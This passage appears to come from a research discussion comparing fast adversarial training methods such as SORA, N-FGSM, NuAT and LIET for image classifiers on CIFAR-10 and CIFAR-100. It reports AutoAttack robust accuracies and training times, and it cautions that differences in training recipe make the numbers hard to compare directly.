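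That 50.45% is not directly comparable with SORA's 43.83% because the training recipes differ. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty methods under one recipe with 100 epochs, weight averaging and softened labels. Their N-FGSM ResNet-18 reached 47.77% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, while the SORA paper reports 43.96% for the same method and architecture. The recipe alone therefore seems to add almost four points, far more than the gap between SORA and N-FGSM on that dataset.

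The benchmark does not include SORA, but its N-FGSM results allow a rough comparison. On CIFAR-10, NuAT reached 50.10% and LIET, which removes label information from the attack, reached 49.99%. If SORA still matched N-FGSM under this recipe, it would trail these two, the best fast methods, by about two points. Training took 1,941 seconds for N-FGSM, 2,605 for LIET and 2,937 for NuAT, compared with 7,027 for PGD with weight averaging, which reached 50.49%. NuAT lost its lead on CIFAR-100, where it reached only 14.41%, compared with 24.86% for N-FGSM and 26.64% for LIET.
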